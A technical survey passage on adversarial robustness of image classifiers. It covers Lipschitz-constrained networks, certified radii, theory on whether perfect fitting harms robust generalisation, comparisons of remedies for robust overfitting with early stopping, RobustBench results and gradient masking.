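The 1-norm of a weight matrix is its largest column sum when each weight is replaced by its absolute value. The simplest way to enforce the limit on this norm is to divide the whole matrix by a number whenever the norm is too large. Kitouni and colleagues instead rescale only the columns that exceed the limit. If the limit is 1 and two columns have sums of 2 and 0.5, dividing the whole matrix gives 1 and 0.25, while rescaling by column gives 1 and 0.5. Both methods give the same guarantee, but rescaling by column leaves the network more flexible. Training computes gradients through this rescaling, so every network it produces meets the limit.

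Limiting the norm of each layer creates a problem with ReLU, the usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU networks whose layers all have norm 1 cannot compute the absolute value |x|, even though its slope is never steeper than 1. An attempt to build |x| could start with 0.5x and −0.5x, the largest equally large pair that the first layer may output. ReLU turns one into 0.5|x| and the other into zero, so their sum is only 0.5|x|.

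GroupSort, an activation function from earlier work, sorts its inputs within small groups instead of cutting them off. Given the same pair, it outputs −0.5|x| and 0.5|x|. Subtracting the first from the second gives exactly |x|, and the last layer still has norm 1. Kitouni and colleagues use GroupSort to fit a complicated, wavy decision boundary in two dimensions with zero loss, so a hard limit need not restrict a network to simple boundaries.

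Two curve-fitting experiments show most clearly what happens between training points. In the first, networks learn a sine curve from points with very little noise, plus one outlier. Unconstrained networks bend sharply to pass through the outlier. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 do not, because no function with that limit can reach the outlier and still fit its neighbours. In the second experiment, part of a logarithmic curve has no training data, and the unconstrained networks behave erratically there while the constrained ones stay smooth.

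(The second experiment also requires the output never to fall as the input rises, so the Lipschitz limit is not the only thing keeping the curves smooth.)

These experiments have one input and many nearby points. The intended application also has few inputs. The LHCb experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, adopted the method to select collision data using four measured features. For images, a 1-norm limit is much less useful against a max-norm attack. If each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, the changes to a CIFAR-10 image can add up to about 96, so the output of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could still change by that much.

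### Certified radii

The L2 norm gives better guarantees for images. Let L be the L2 Lipschitz constant of the network's logits, and let m be the margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the highest other one. If an attack moves the logits by a distance s, the difference between two of them can change by at most √2·s, which happens when one falls and the other rises equally. A perturbation of length r moves the logits by at most Lr. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

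$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

For m = 0.8 and L = 1, the protected radius is 0.57. This radius is certified, meaning it holds against every attack and can be computed without running any.

A max-norm perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74. Certifying against all such perturbations with a Lipschitz bound requires a margin of 2.46 when the Lipschitz constant L is 1. A certified L2 radius of 0.57 covers max-norm perturbations only up to about 2.6/255.

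The same reasoning limits the robust generalisation gap, at least when measured by the loss. Moving the logits by a distance s changes the cross-entropy loss by at most √2·s. On any image, new or old, the robust loss therefore exceeds the clean loss by at most √2·Lε, where ε is the L2 radius. It follows that

$$\text{robust gap} \ \le\ \text{clean gap} + \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon,$$

where each gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. For L = 1 and the L2 radius of 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used, the last term is 0.71. It stays the same however long training continues, which is exactly what the losses in earlier sections could not promise. For max-norm attacks at 8/255 it is 2.46, more than the 2.3 from uniform guessing, so the bound is of little use there.

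Robust overfitting can still occur with a fixed Lipschitz constant because the certified radius also depends on the margin. Late in training, margins on new images can shrink while margins on training images grow.

The network can also still memorise labels. For example, two images with different labels, one of them wrong, might be an L2 distance of 5 apart. With L = 1, the difference between the two logits can change by up to 7.1 from one image to the other, so the network can fit both labels with a margin of 3.5 and protect each image up to a radius of 2.5. In the sine experiment the bad point was too close to its neighbours for this, but an isolated photograph with a misleading label might be far enough from other images.

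Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the attack. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 prototype classifier by Voráček and Hein with 80.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.5% certified accuracy. The certificate uses a perceptual distance, designed to match how different two images look to people, so the certified figure is not comparable with results at 8/255. The gap of about 40 points between clean and certified accuracy is still a sign of how hard it is to prove robustness. Some uncertified images may still be robust, because a certificate fails whenever the bound is too loose.

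### The cost of a hard limit

The scale of the logits makes Lipschitz networks awkward to train. If the correct logit is 0.8 above nine equal others, the correct class gets a probability of only 20% and the cross-entropy loss is 1.62, even though the prediction is correct and certified up to a radius of 0.57. Training with this loss therefore keeps favouring larger margins on images that are already safe, which may worsen results on difficult ones. Kitouni and colleagues note that the usual losses may not be the best choice for such networks.

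The data impose a more basic trade-off between a low loss and a low Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) minimise the average loss over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most α, not only those that a particular network can compute. They show that for any required level of loss there is a lowest possible Lipschitz constant, which depends only on the loss function and the data distribution.

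For two training points a distance D apart with targets 0 and 1, the outputs can differ by at most αD. If αD = 0.4, the best outputs are 0.3 and 0.7, and the squared error is 0.09 at each point. Zero error requires α to be at least 1/D, whatever the architecture or training method.

Krishnan and colleagues also show where a hard limit on the function's steepness changes the solution. Their dual variable takes a separate value at every input and is zero wherever the function is less steep than the limit, α, so the function there just follows the data. The solution becomes smoother than a fit to the data alone only where the limit binds. By contrast, a penalty with a single fixed weight keeps flattening the function even where it is already flat enough.

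The theory guarantees that the exact solution meets the limit at practically every input. The training method that they derive from it is less strict. It chooses a set of sample points, connects nearby ones, and requires

$$|v_r - v_s| \le \alpha\,|X_r - X_s|$$

for every connected pair, where v is the output at sample point X. (The Lagrangian printed in the paper has α where this condition, once squared, needs α².) In their example, 10,000 points in a square belong to one of two classes, and the method uses up to 500 sample points, each connected to its ten nearest neighbours. A new input gets the output of the closest sample point.

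The resulting function is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, so an arbitrarily small change to an input near a border can change the output. With 500 points in a unit square, neighbours are about 0.04 apart, which keeps the jumps small. Photographs with 3,072 pixel values are much further apart, and the number of sample points needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the dimension. This hard constraint therefore has the same weakness as the penalties, because in practice the method enforces it only at a finite set of points. Limiting the norm of every layer avoids that problem, but the resulting bound may be far above the network's real sensitivity.

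## Whether a perfect fit to the training set is harmful in itself

A network interpolates when it fits every training image, including the attacked versions. If interpolation itself causes the harm in robust overfitting, training needs regularisation even when every label is right. If interpolation is harmful only when labels are wrong, images are few or the attack is strong, better data or a different network could be enough. Nobody can yet prove either claim for deep networks on photographs. The existing proofs concern linear classifiers and very small networks on artificial data, and some support the first claim while others support the second.

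### Ridge regression without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, rule out label noise from the start. Their inputs are standard normal vectors with d coordinates, and the target is exactly θ*·x, where θ* is an unknown vector of length 1. With fewer examples than coordinates, many weight vectors fit all n examples perfectly. Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

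$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \theta\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

As the ridge parameter λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits every example. Gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same vector. A positive λ makes the weight vector shorter but the fit imperfect, an effect similar to that of early stopping.

The attacker may change x by an L2 length of up to ε, but only at right angles to θ*, so the correct answer never changes. The robust risk is the average squared error under this attack. It depends on two quantities: the parallel error P, which is the squared error of the weights along θ*, and the orthogonal error O, which is the squared length of the weights in all other directions:

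$$P + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,O + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,O\,(P+O)}.$$

Without an attack, this is just P + O. With one, O counts for more, because the attacker can exploit only the weights in the wrong directions. For d = 2n and ε = 0.4, the formulas give these values when n is large:

| Ridge parameter | P | O | Risk without attack | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ → 0 (perfect fit) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
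| λ = 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The ridge penalty makes the clean predictions slightly worse and the robust ones slightly better. The perfect fit does more harm when d = 8n, where its robust risk is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. But the best ridge solution's robust risk is barely below 1.00, so the penalty helps mostly by pushing the model's predictions close to zero.

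This regression model also involves no adversarial training. Donhauser and colleagues left it out because ordinary attacks would prevent a perfect fit, and attacks orthogonal to θ* would reveal θ*, which the model is supposed to estimate.

### Adversarial training of a linear classifier

The classification results are closer to the usual setting. The label is the sign of the input's first coordinate, and the classifier is a logistic regression trained against max-norm attacks with a ridge penalty of strength λ. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin on the attacked training examples.

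With 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the classifier already classified every attacked training example correctly at a moderate λ. Reducing λ far below that value raised robust error substantially. Running gradient descent for longer also raised it, and early stopping avoided the increase.

Ordinary attacks introduce some label noise here. About 8% of examples have a first coordinate within 0.1 of zero, so an attack can push them across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that leave the first coordinate alone. The robust error was about the same and still rose as λ approached zero. Overfitting in this model therefore doesn't require wrong labels, either in the data or after the attack.

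They conjecture that the harm comes from maximising the smallest margin. The true classifier has an average margin of 0.80, but the smallest among 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001. To raise that minimum, training puts weight on thousands of irrelevant coordinates that happen to separate these examples, all of which the attacker can use. With a larger penalty λ, training mostly raises the average margin and keeps more of the weight on the first coordinate. Their simulations support this account. Flipping some training labels even lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier, because the data were no longer separable. A well-chosen λ still did better at every noise level.

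The damage here comes from which of the many perfect fits gradient descent selects. The true classifier also fits every training example under attacks that don't change the first coordinate, and its robust error is zero, so the result doesn't show that a perfect fit is harmful in itself.

The timing also differs from that of robust overfitting on images. In the linear simulation, robust error was still rising long after the classifier had fitted every attacked example, whereas on CIFAR-10 it starts to rise while a ResNet-18 still misclassifies about 40% of the attacked training images. Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping helped small neural networks on a cleaned-up version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 3, so the effect is not limited to linear models.

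### Which norm to penalise

A ridge penalty is an odd choice against a max-norm attack, because it depends on the L2 norm of the weights, while the attack lowers the margin by ε times their L1 norm. A classifier with a weight of 1 on a single coordinate and one with weights of 1/√d on all d coordinates both have an L2 norm of 1, so they get the same penalty. But the L1 norm is 1 for the first classifier and about 55 for the second when d = 3,072.

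Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, compare penalties of the form

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j|^r$$

for adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data. They derive the exact robust error in the limit where n and d grow in a fixed ratio, and they tune λ separately for each r. Without an attack, r = 2 works best. As the radius of a max-norm attack grows, the best r falls smoothly to 1, with values in between at intermediate radii. The L1 penalty has its largest advantage when examples are few and the attack is strong.

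More generally, they find that the best penalty under a strong attack often uses the dual of the attacker's norm. A bound on the robust generalisation gap suggests why, since it contains a term that grows with ε times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows.

On this analysis, a solution can be bad because it has the wrong kind of regularisation, not only because it has too little. The analysis is hard to apply to deep networks, where an L1 penalty on all the weights does not directly limit sensitivity to pixels. Rice and colleagues tried such a penalty on CIFAR-10, and it did worse than early stopping.

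### Robustness only at the training points

A network can fit every attacked training image, do well on clean test images and still fail on attacked ones. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct one explicitly. They start with a classifier f that is accurate on clean images but not robust, and assume that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. The new classifier is

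$$g(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It answers correctly everywhere in the neighbourhoods of the training images, and elsewhere it is as vulnerable as f.

Li and Li show that a ReLU network can approximate this function with roughly n × d parameters on top of those needed for f. They also prove that for some data distributions, every truly robust network needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d. Memorising the neighbourhoods may therefore take far fewer parameters than learning to be robust.

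For CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million, which amounts to storing the whole training set. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so if it memorises neighbourhoods, it must do so more efficiently. The exponential lower bound is a worst case, and photographs are probably easier than that. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained one Wide ResNet architecture to 45% robust accuracy without generated images and to 67% with 20 million of them, so a lack of capacity can't explain the lower figure.

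### Three stages of training

The construction shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. For this, Li and Li analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of patches. One patch contains a signal that points in opposite directions for the two classes, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch and is strong enough to remove almost the entire signal. The network then goes through three stages:

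1. It learns the signal well enough to classify clean images.
2. Signal learning nearly stops, because attacked images contain almost no signal to learn from.
3. It memorises the noise in each training image until it classifies the attacked versions correctly.

Suppose the signal has length 10, the attack reduces it to 0.1, and the network cubes each filter's response. A filter with a weight of 0.1 along the signal outputs 1 on a clean image and 0.000001 on an attacked one. The memorised noise makes up for the missing signal on attacked training images, but a new image has different noise. Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both approach zero, while robust test error is at least about one half.

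The simulation matches this pattern, with 100% robust accuracy in training and 17.5% in testing. However, it uses a signal of length 10 and an attack radius of 10, so the attacker can erase the signal completely, and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy on new data. The theorem assumes a slightly weaker attack that leaves a robust solution possible, and the simulation doesn't test that case.

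In Wide ResNets of different widths trained on CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy rose from 64.2% for the narrowest to 99.6% for the widest. The robust generalisation gap stayed large at first, then gradually shrank as the networks widened, so a closer fit did not always mean a larger gap.

### When a perfect fit does no harm

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still does almost as well on new data as any model could. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, argued that this also happens in adversarial training, at least for linear classifiers under moderate attacks. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that Chen, Cao and Gu never showed that their classifier has a small robust training error, and prove a result for two-layer networks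 that includes this step.

One analysis uses data similar to the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each example is a signal, μ or −μ, plus random noise, but a small share β of the labels is wrong. If the dimension d is large enough compared with the number of training examples n, adversarial training fits every attacked example, including those with wrong labels. If the attack is also weak enough compared with the signal, robust test error is close to β, the lowest possible rate.

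Schmidt and colleagues' linear classifier, which averages the training examples times their labels, shows how this can work. Take 100 examples in 50,000 dimensions, with a signal of length 16, standard normal noise and ten wrong labels. The average distances from the decision boundary are then roughly:

| Kind of example | Distance on the side of its label |
|---|---|
| Training example, correct label | 27 |
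| Training example, wrong label | 11 |
| New example, correct label | 8 |

Each training example adds its own noise to the weights, and this pushes the example far onto its label's side of the decision boundary. In high dimensions, that noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in any new example, so memorising a wrong label does little harm to predictions on new examples.

Whether fitting the training set is harmful can depend on the strength of the attack. At an L2 radius of 5, this classifier gets every attacked training example right, and its error on new attacked examples is barely above the 10% caused by wrong labels. At a radius of 10, it still fits nearly all the attacked training examples but gets about 98% of new ones wrong. A classifier that used only the signal would almost never misclassify a correctly labelled example at that radius.

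Wang and colleagues see no conflict between their guarantee and the robust overfitting observed on images, because the guarantee covers only particular data and limited attacks. In their simulations with 100 examples and 10% wrong labels, robust training loss went to zero and robust test error approached 10%. The simulations used 500 to 1,500 dimensions, well below the n² = 10,000 that the theorem requires, so its conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

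Whether a perfect fit is harmful also depends on the training method. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) prove that the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data exactly is always vulnerable to adversarial attacks in the settings where overfitting is benign for clean data. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, no ridge parameter makes both the clean and the adversarial risk small. Both results are for linear regression, not the adversarially trained classifiers that Wang and colleagues study.

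### Vision transformers

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each patch contributes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified version with one attention layer. One patch contains a signal of length ‖μ‖, and the others contain noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate. The labels are all correct, so the only thing to memorise is noise in the images. Their condition uses the signal-to-noise ratio

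$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}.$$

If the radius is below about ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the network's width, attention learns to pick out the signal patch. A perfect fit is then benign as long as n·SNR² exceeds some constant. At larger radii, attention stays spread evenly over the patches, and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still overfit benignly, but it needs a larger n·SNR² and more training steps. In both cases robust test error is at most

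$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right).$$

This bound can't hold for every radius up to ‖μ‖, although the formula suggests it does. The signals of the two classes are perpendicular, so they are √2·‖μ‖ apart. An attacker with a radius of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to the midpoint, where no classifier can tell them apart. The theorem limits the radius to an unspecified constant times ‖μ‖, and that constant must be no more than 0.71.

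In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples, robust accuracy was high only when n·SNR² was large enough, where n is the number of training examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but they added Gaussian noise to the images to control the signal-to-noise ratio. Their basic attack strength was only 5% of the signal.

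### Deep networks that exist on paper

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that infinitely many deep networks have almost no adversarial training error and nearly the best possible robust error on new data. The proof assumes that the classes are at least 2ε apart, that the true class probabilities vary smoothly, and that one class is always clearly more likely than the other. If the probabilities are smooth enough, one of these networks needs only slightly more parameters than there are training examples. This is compatible with Li and Li's exponential lower bound, which allows much less regular data.

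Shi and colleagues show that a perfect fit to the training set is not always harmful. However, they build their harmless examples using knowledge of the data distribution, which isn't available during training, so training may never produce such networks.

### How the assumptions compare with image training

| Source | Classifier | Training labels | Examples n, dimensions d | Attack | Perfect fit |
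|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donhauser and colleagues | Linear | All correct | d larger than n | Small change per coordinate | Harmful |
| Li and Li | Two-layer convolutional | All correct | n may be any power of d | Removes nearly all the signal | Harmful |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer | A few wrong | d above n² | Moderate share of the signal | Benign |
| Zhang and colleagues | One attention layer | All correct | d above n² | Moderate share of the signal | Benign |
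| Shi and colleagues | Deep, built by hand | May be noisy | Any | At most half the distance between classes | Benign for some networks |

Most of these models have far more dimensions (d) than training examples (n), whereas CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images for each of its 3,072 pixel values. Having d above n² would require more than 2.5 billion pixel values per image. The proofs of benign overfitting rely on the noise in different examples being nearly perpendicular, which is impossible for 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions. A deep network's internal features may have more dimensions, but nobody has shown that the proofs apply to them. Donhauser and colleagues' model has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its d is larger than n.

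The attack radius looks more favourable to benign overfitting. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement that CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in the max norm. The usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is far too small to turn a training image into one of another class. However, networks may rely on patterns much weaker than the difference between two images. An attack could erase those patterns and leave the network to memorise the rest, as in Li and Li's model.

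Nearly all CIFAR-10 labels are correct for the original images, although some attacked images look like another class even to people.

Experiments on images weakly favour the view that a perfect fit is harmful only under some conditions. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust at the end of training, even though they can fit the training images more easily. Dong, Liu and Shang saw almost no robust overfitting when they trained only on the easier half of CIFAR-10. This evidence is not conclusive, because neither study compared networks with equally perfect fits.

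### An experiment that could decide

A better test would start from a network that is already robust, such as the Wide ResNet that reached 67% robust accuracy after training with generated images. Adversarial training would then continue on only the 50,000 original photographs until the network classified all of them correctly under a strong attack. If robust test accuracy stayed near 67%, a perfect fit would be harmless when training starts from a robust network.

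If accuracy fell, ambiguous labels could still be the cause, so the run should be repeated without the images that people misread after an attack. A second network should train for just as long on fresh generated images, to check whether the extra training itself lowers accuracy. If accuracy still fell only for the network that fitted the cleaned photographs, the case for regularisation even when labels are clean would be strong. It would be stronger if accuracy fell only after the network had fitted every image, as in the linear model of Donhauser and colleagues.

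## Whether the remedies do better than stopping early

Early stopping requires only some held-out images and an attack on them at every epoch. To be worth using, another remedy for robust overfitting should beat an early-stopped network. Beating the same network at the end of training is much easier, because by then it has lost several points of robust accuracy.

### Holding the peak or raising it

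Suppose ordinary adversarial training peaks at 48% robust accuracy and ends at 42%. A remedy that peaks at 48% and stays there is convenient, but early stopping would have given an equally robust network. A remedy that peaks at 51% and ends at 50% gives a more robust network than early stopping. Comparing each remedy's final network with that of ordinary training would show gains of six and eight points, but the gains over early stopping are zero and two.

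A remedy can also appear to help only because the test attack is too weak. The loss-scaling version of MLCAT, for example, did well under PGD but badly under the stronger AutoAttack.

Telling these outcomes apart requires the AutoAttack accuracy of the best and final checkpoints, with and without the remedy. Researchers should use validation images to choose the best checkpoint, as in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. By that test, BETA training keeps accuracy at its peak until training ends but does not raise the peak. *Does simple trump complex?* sets aside 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for validation. It also leaves out weight averaging and generated images, so that differences between its networks come from the loss.

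If a defence adds an unusual component to the network, AutoAttack may fail too. Testing the defence then requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that component.

### Eight methods with the same training schedule

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eight methods. Each run lasted 120 epochs and used ten PGD steps per batch at a radius of 8/255. The accuracies are under AutoAttack, and the last column compares each final network with the early-stopped PGD network:

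| Method | What it changes | Best | Final | Final minus 46.33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | – | 46.33% | 41.36% | −4.97 |
| ALP | Penalises differences between clean and attacked logits | 46.13% | 41.88% | −4.45 |
| TRADES | Penalises differences between predictions | 48.04% | 46.80% | +0.47 |
| MART | Treats misclassified images differently | 47.45% | 43.65% | −2.68 |
| MAIL | Gives more weight to images near the boundary | 45.16% | 43.02% | −3.31 |
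| CFA | Adjusts the training settings for each class | 48.40% | 47.74% | +1.41 |
| RAT | Adds random noise to the weights | 45.20% | 44.30% | −2.03 |
| PIAT with NMSE | Averages weights between epochs, aligns logits | 48.80% | 47.97% | +1.64 |

Only three methods produced a final network more accurate than the early-stopped PGD network, and none beat early-stopped TRADES, which had 48.04% accuracy. On the other datasets, the final network from PIAT, the paper's own method, was more accurate than early-stopped TRADES, with 25.13% compared with 23.91% on CIFAR-100 and 49.82% compared with 46.59% on SVHN.

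The results for the best checkpoints may be slightly too high, because Liu, Yang and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images and had no separate validation set. Their PGD baseline is also rather weak. Other studies in the earlier sections got 47.6% to 48.0% from an early-stopped ResNet-18, and PIAT's final network would have almost no advantage over that.

Unlike ordinary weight averaging, PIAT starts each new epoch from the averaged weights. After epoch n, the old average makes up (n + 1)/(n + 10) of the new average, which is 18% after the first epoch and 93% after the 120th. Late in training, the network therefore keeps only about 7% of each epoch's change to its weights. This could limit how closely it fits the training images, much as stopping early does.

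### Single-step methods with and without AutoAttack

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared mostly single-step methods, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are some of their results:

| Method | Attack steps per batch | 50-step PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 55.20% | 49.46% | 49.46% |
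| FGSM-PGK | 1 | 55.36% | 48.94% | 48.85% |
| DDG | 1 | 59.33% | 48.08% | 48.06% |
| TDAT | 1 | 55.41% | 48.06% | 47.26% |
| MART | 10 | 53.53% | 47.74% | 47.46% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 48.51% | 44.54% | 44.54% |
| Random start with projection | 1 | 45.96% | 42.80% | 42.80% |

The small declines are weak evidence about robust overfitting because the schedule in effect stopped every method early. Training lasted 110 epochs and the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100, so each run ended soon after the point where robustness usually peaks. MART's robustness on Tiny-ImageNet still fell from 15.53% to 9.26% in that time, while the robustness of LAS-AWP, which combines learned attack settings with weight perturbation, did not fall.

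The comparison is more useful for judging peak robustness and compute. FGSM-PGK, which starts each attack from earlier perturbations, came within about half a point of LAS-AWP's accuracy under AutoAttack, although it uses one attack step instead of ten.

DDG, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, uses larger perturbations on images that the network classifies confidently and adjusts the labels of images it misclassifies. They conclude that DDG surpasses LAS-AWP with about a tenth of the computation. DDG scores 4.1 points higher than LAS-AWP under PGD but 1.4 points lower under AutoAttack.

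Zhao and colleagues' test of DDG's components shows part of the reason. Without the label adjustment, accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 60.44% to 58.21%. But accuracy rose from 49.86% to 50.87% under the C&W attack, which works on the difference between the correct logit and a wrong one. The label adjustment seems to make cross-entropy attacks less effective without making the network more robust. They did not run AutoAttack in this test.

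*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar difference for another single-step method. A Wide ResNet had 51.31% accuracy under 50 PGD steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, introduced a public leaderboard that tests submitted networks with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any of these evaluations has found. The table shows the top five CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 on RobustBench, followed by two networks trained without additional images:

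| Entry | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 73.10% | 93.60% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller network | 71.59% | 93.11% | WRN-82-8 | 300 million |
| Modified architecture | 71.07% | 93.27% | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million |
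| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 70.69% | 93.25% | WRN-70-16 | 50 million |
| Best without additional images | 58.09% | 86.10% | WRN-34-20 | none |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 53.42% | 85.34% | WRN-34-20 | none |

(WRN stands for Wide ResNet, followed by its depth and width factor.)

The networks of Bartoldson and Wang are very large and were trained with generated images and a TRADES-style loss. The last two rows give the fairest comparison with early stopping, since they share an architecture and use no additional images. They differ by 4.7 points, which reflects the combined effect of all the changes to the training method. The leading network is another 15.6 points ahead, but it is much larger and needed far more compute.

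RobustBench lists one network per entry and does not compare best and final checkpoints, so it can show that a method raises peak robust accuracy but not that the accuracy lasts until the end of training. The ranking has also changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 robust models across four RobustBench tracks in July 2026 and found none published after 2024.

Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture, and the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average.

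### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines gradient masking as the absence of useful gradients for finding adversarial examples. These examples still exist, but gradient attacks such as PGD can't find them. Seven defences presented at one 2018 conference relied on this effect.

MeanSparse, which ranks second on RobustBench, adds a filter to an already trained network. The filter reduces small variations of each internal feature around its average. Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and the filter sets everything between −0.2 and 0.2 to 0. At 0.15, both the output and the gradient are 0, so an attacker following the gradient has no reason to push the feature further, even though a change to 0.25 would get through.

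An attacker can avoid this problem with a technique called BPDA. The attack runs the real filter when it computes the network's output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. On RobustBench, this removed the whole gain in both CIFAR-10 cases, and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking shows the same result:

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
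|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Modified architecture, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appeared to add one to two points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but under BPDA all three networks that used it were less robust than the originals. Bunzel's survey uses only the AutoAttack figures, so it still ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

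A loss can also cause masking, even without a filter. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. One network had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but 10.42% under AutoAttack. Someone choosing by PGD accuracy would pick the second network, which has about half the first's accuracy under AutoAttack.

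The second network's accuracy was 12.15% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A network for which such an attack works much better than PGD is probably masking its gradients. Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if PGD accuracy was at least eight points higher than accuracy under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked runs out of ten was:

| TRADES penalty weight | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
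|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual weight of 6 is therefore fairly safe, but studies that try lower weights need to evaluate with more than PGD. In runs with gradient masking, the model was sometimes more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones, much as in catastrophic overfitting. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

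Softened labels can mask gradients as well, at least in single-step training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately builds a misleading defence from single-step attacks, large random starts and label smoothing. DDG also uses a single-step attack and softened labels, so masking might explain some of the 11-point difference between its accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack.

A difference between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack doesn't prove gradient masking, though. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) tested a ResNet-18 that showed no signs of masking. Its accuracy was 56.15% under 1,000 PGD steps and 50.88% under AutoAttack. GAMA-PGD, another gradient attack, lowered it to 51.40% in 100 steps, so the gradients were useful and plain PGD used them poorly.

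*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes another check, in which the attacker is allowed to set every pixel to mid-grey. The attacker can then make all images identical, so if a network still classifies many of them correctly, the attack probably failed because the network masks its gradients.

For networks without unusual components, AutoAttack seems to be enough to measure robustness. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* added an attack that targets many wrong classes, and accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 points, including for networks trained with AWP.

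### Results that rest on PGD

Rice and colleagues used the PGD attack to compare weight penalties, cutout, mixup and pseudo-labelled images, and the evidence for DALE also comes from PGD. This matters most for DALE, because its claimed improvement could disappear under a stronger attack.

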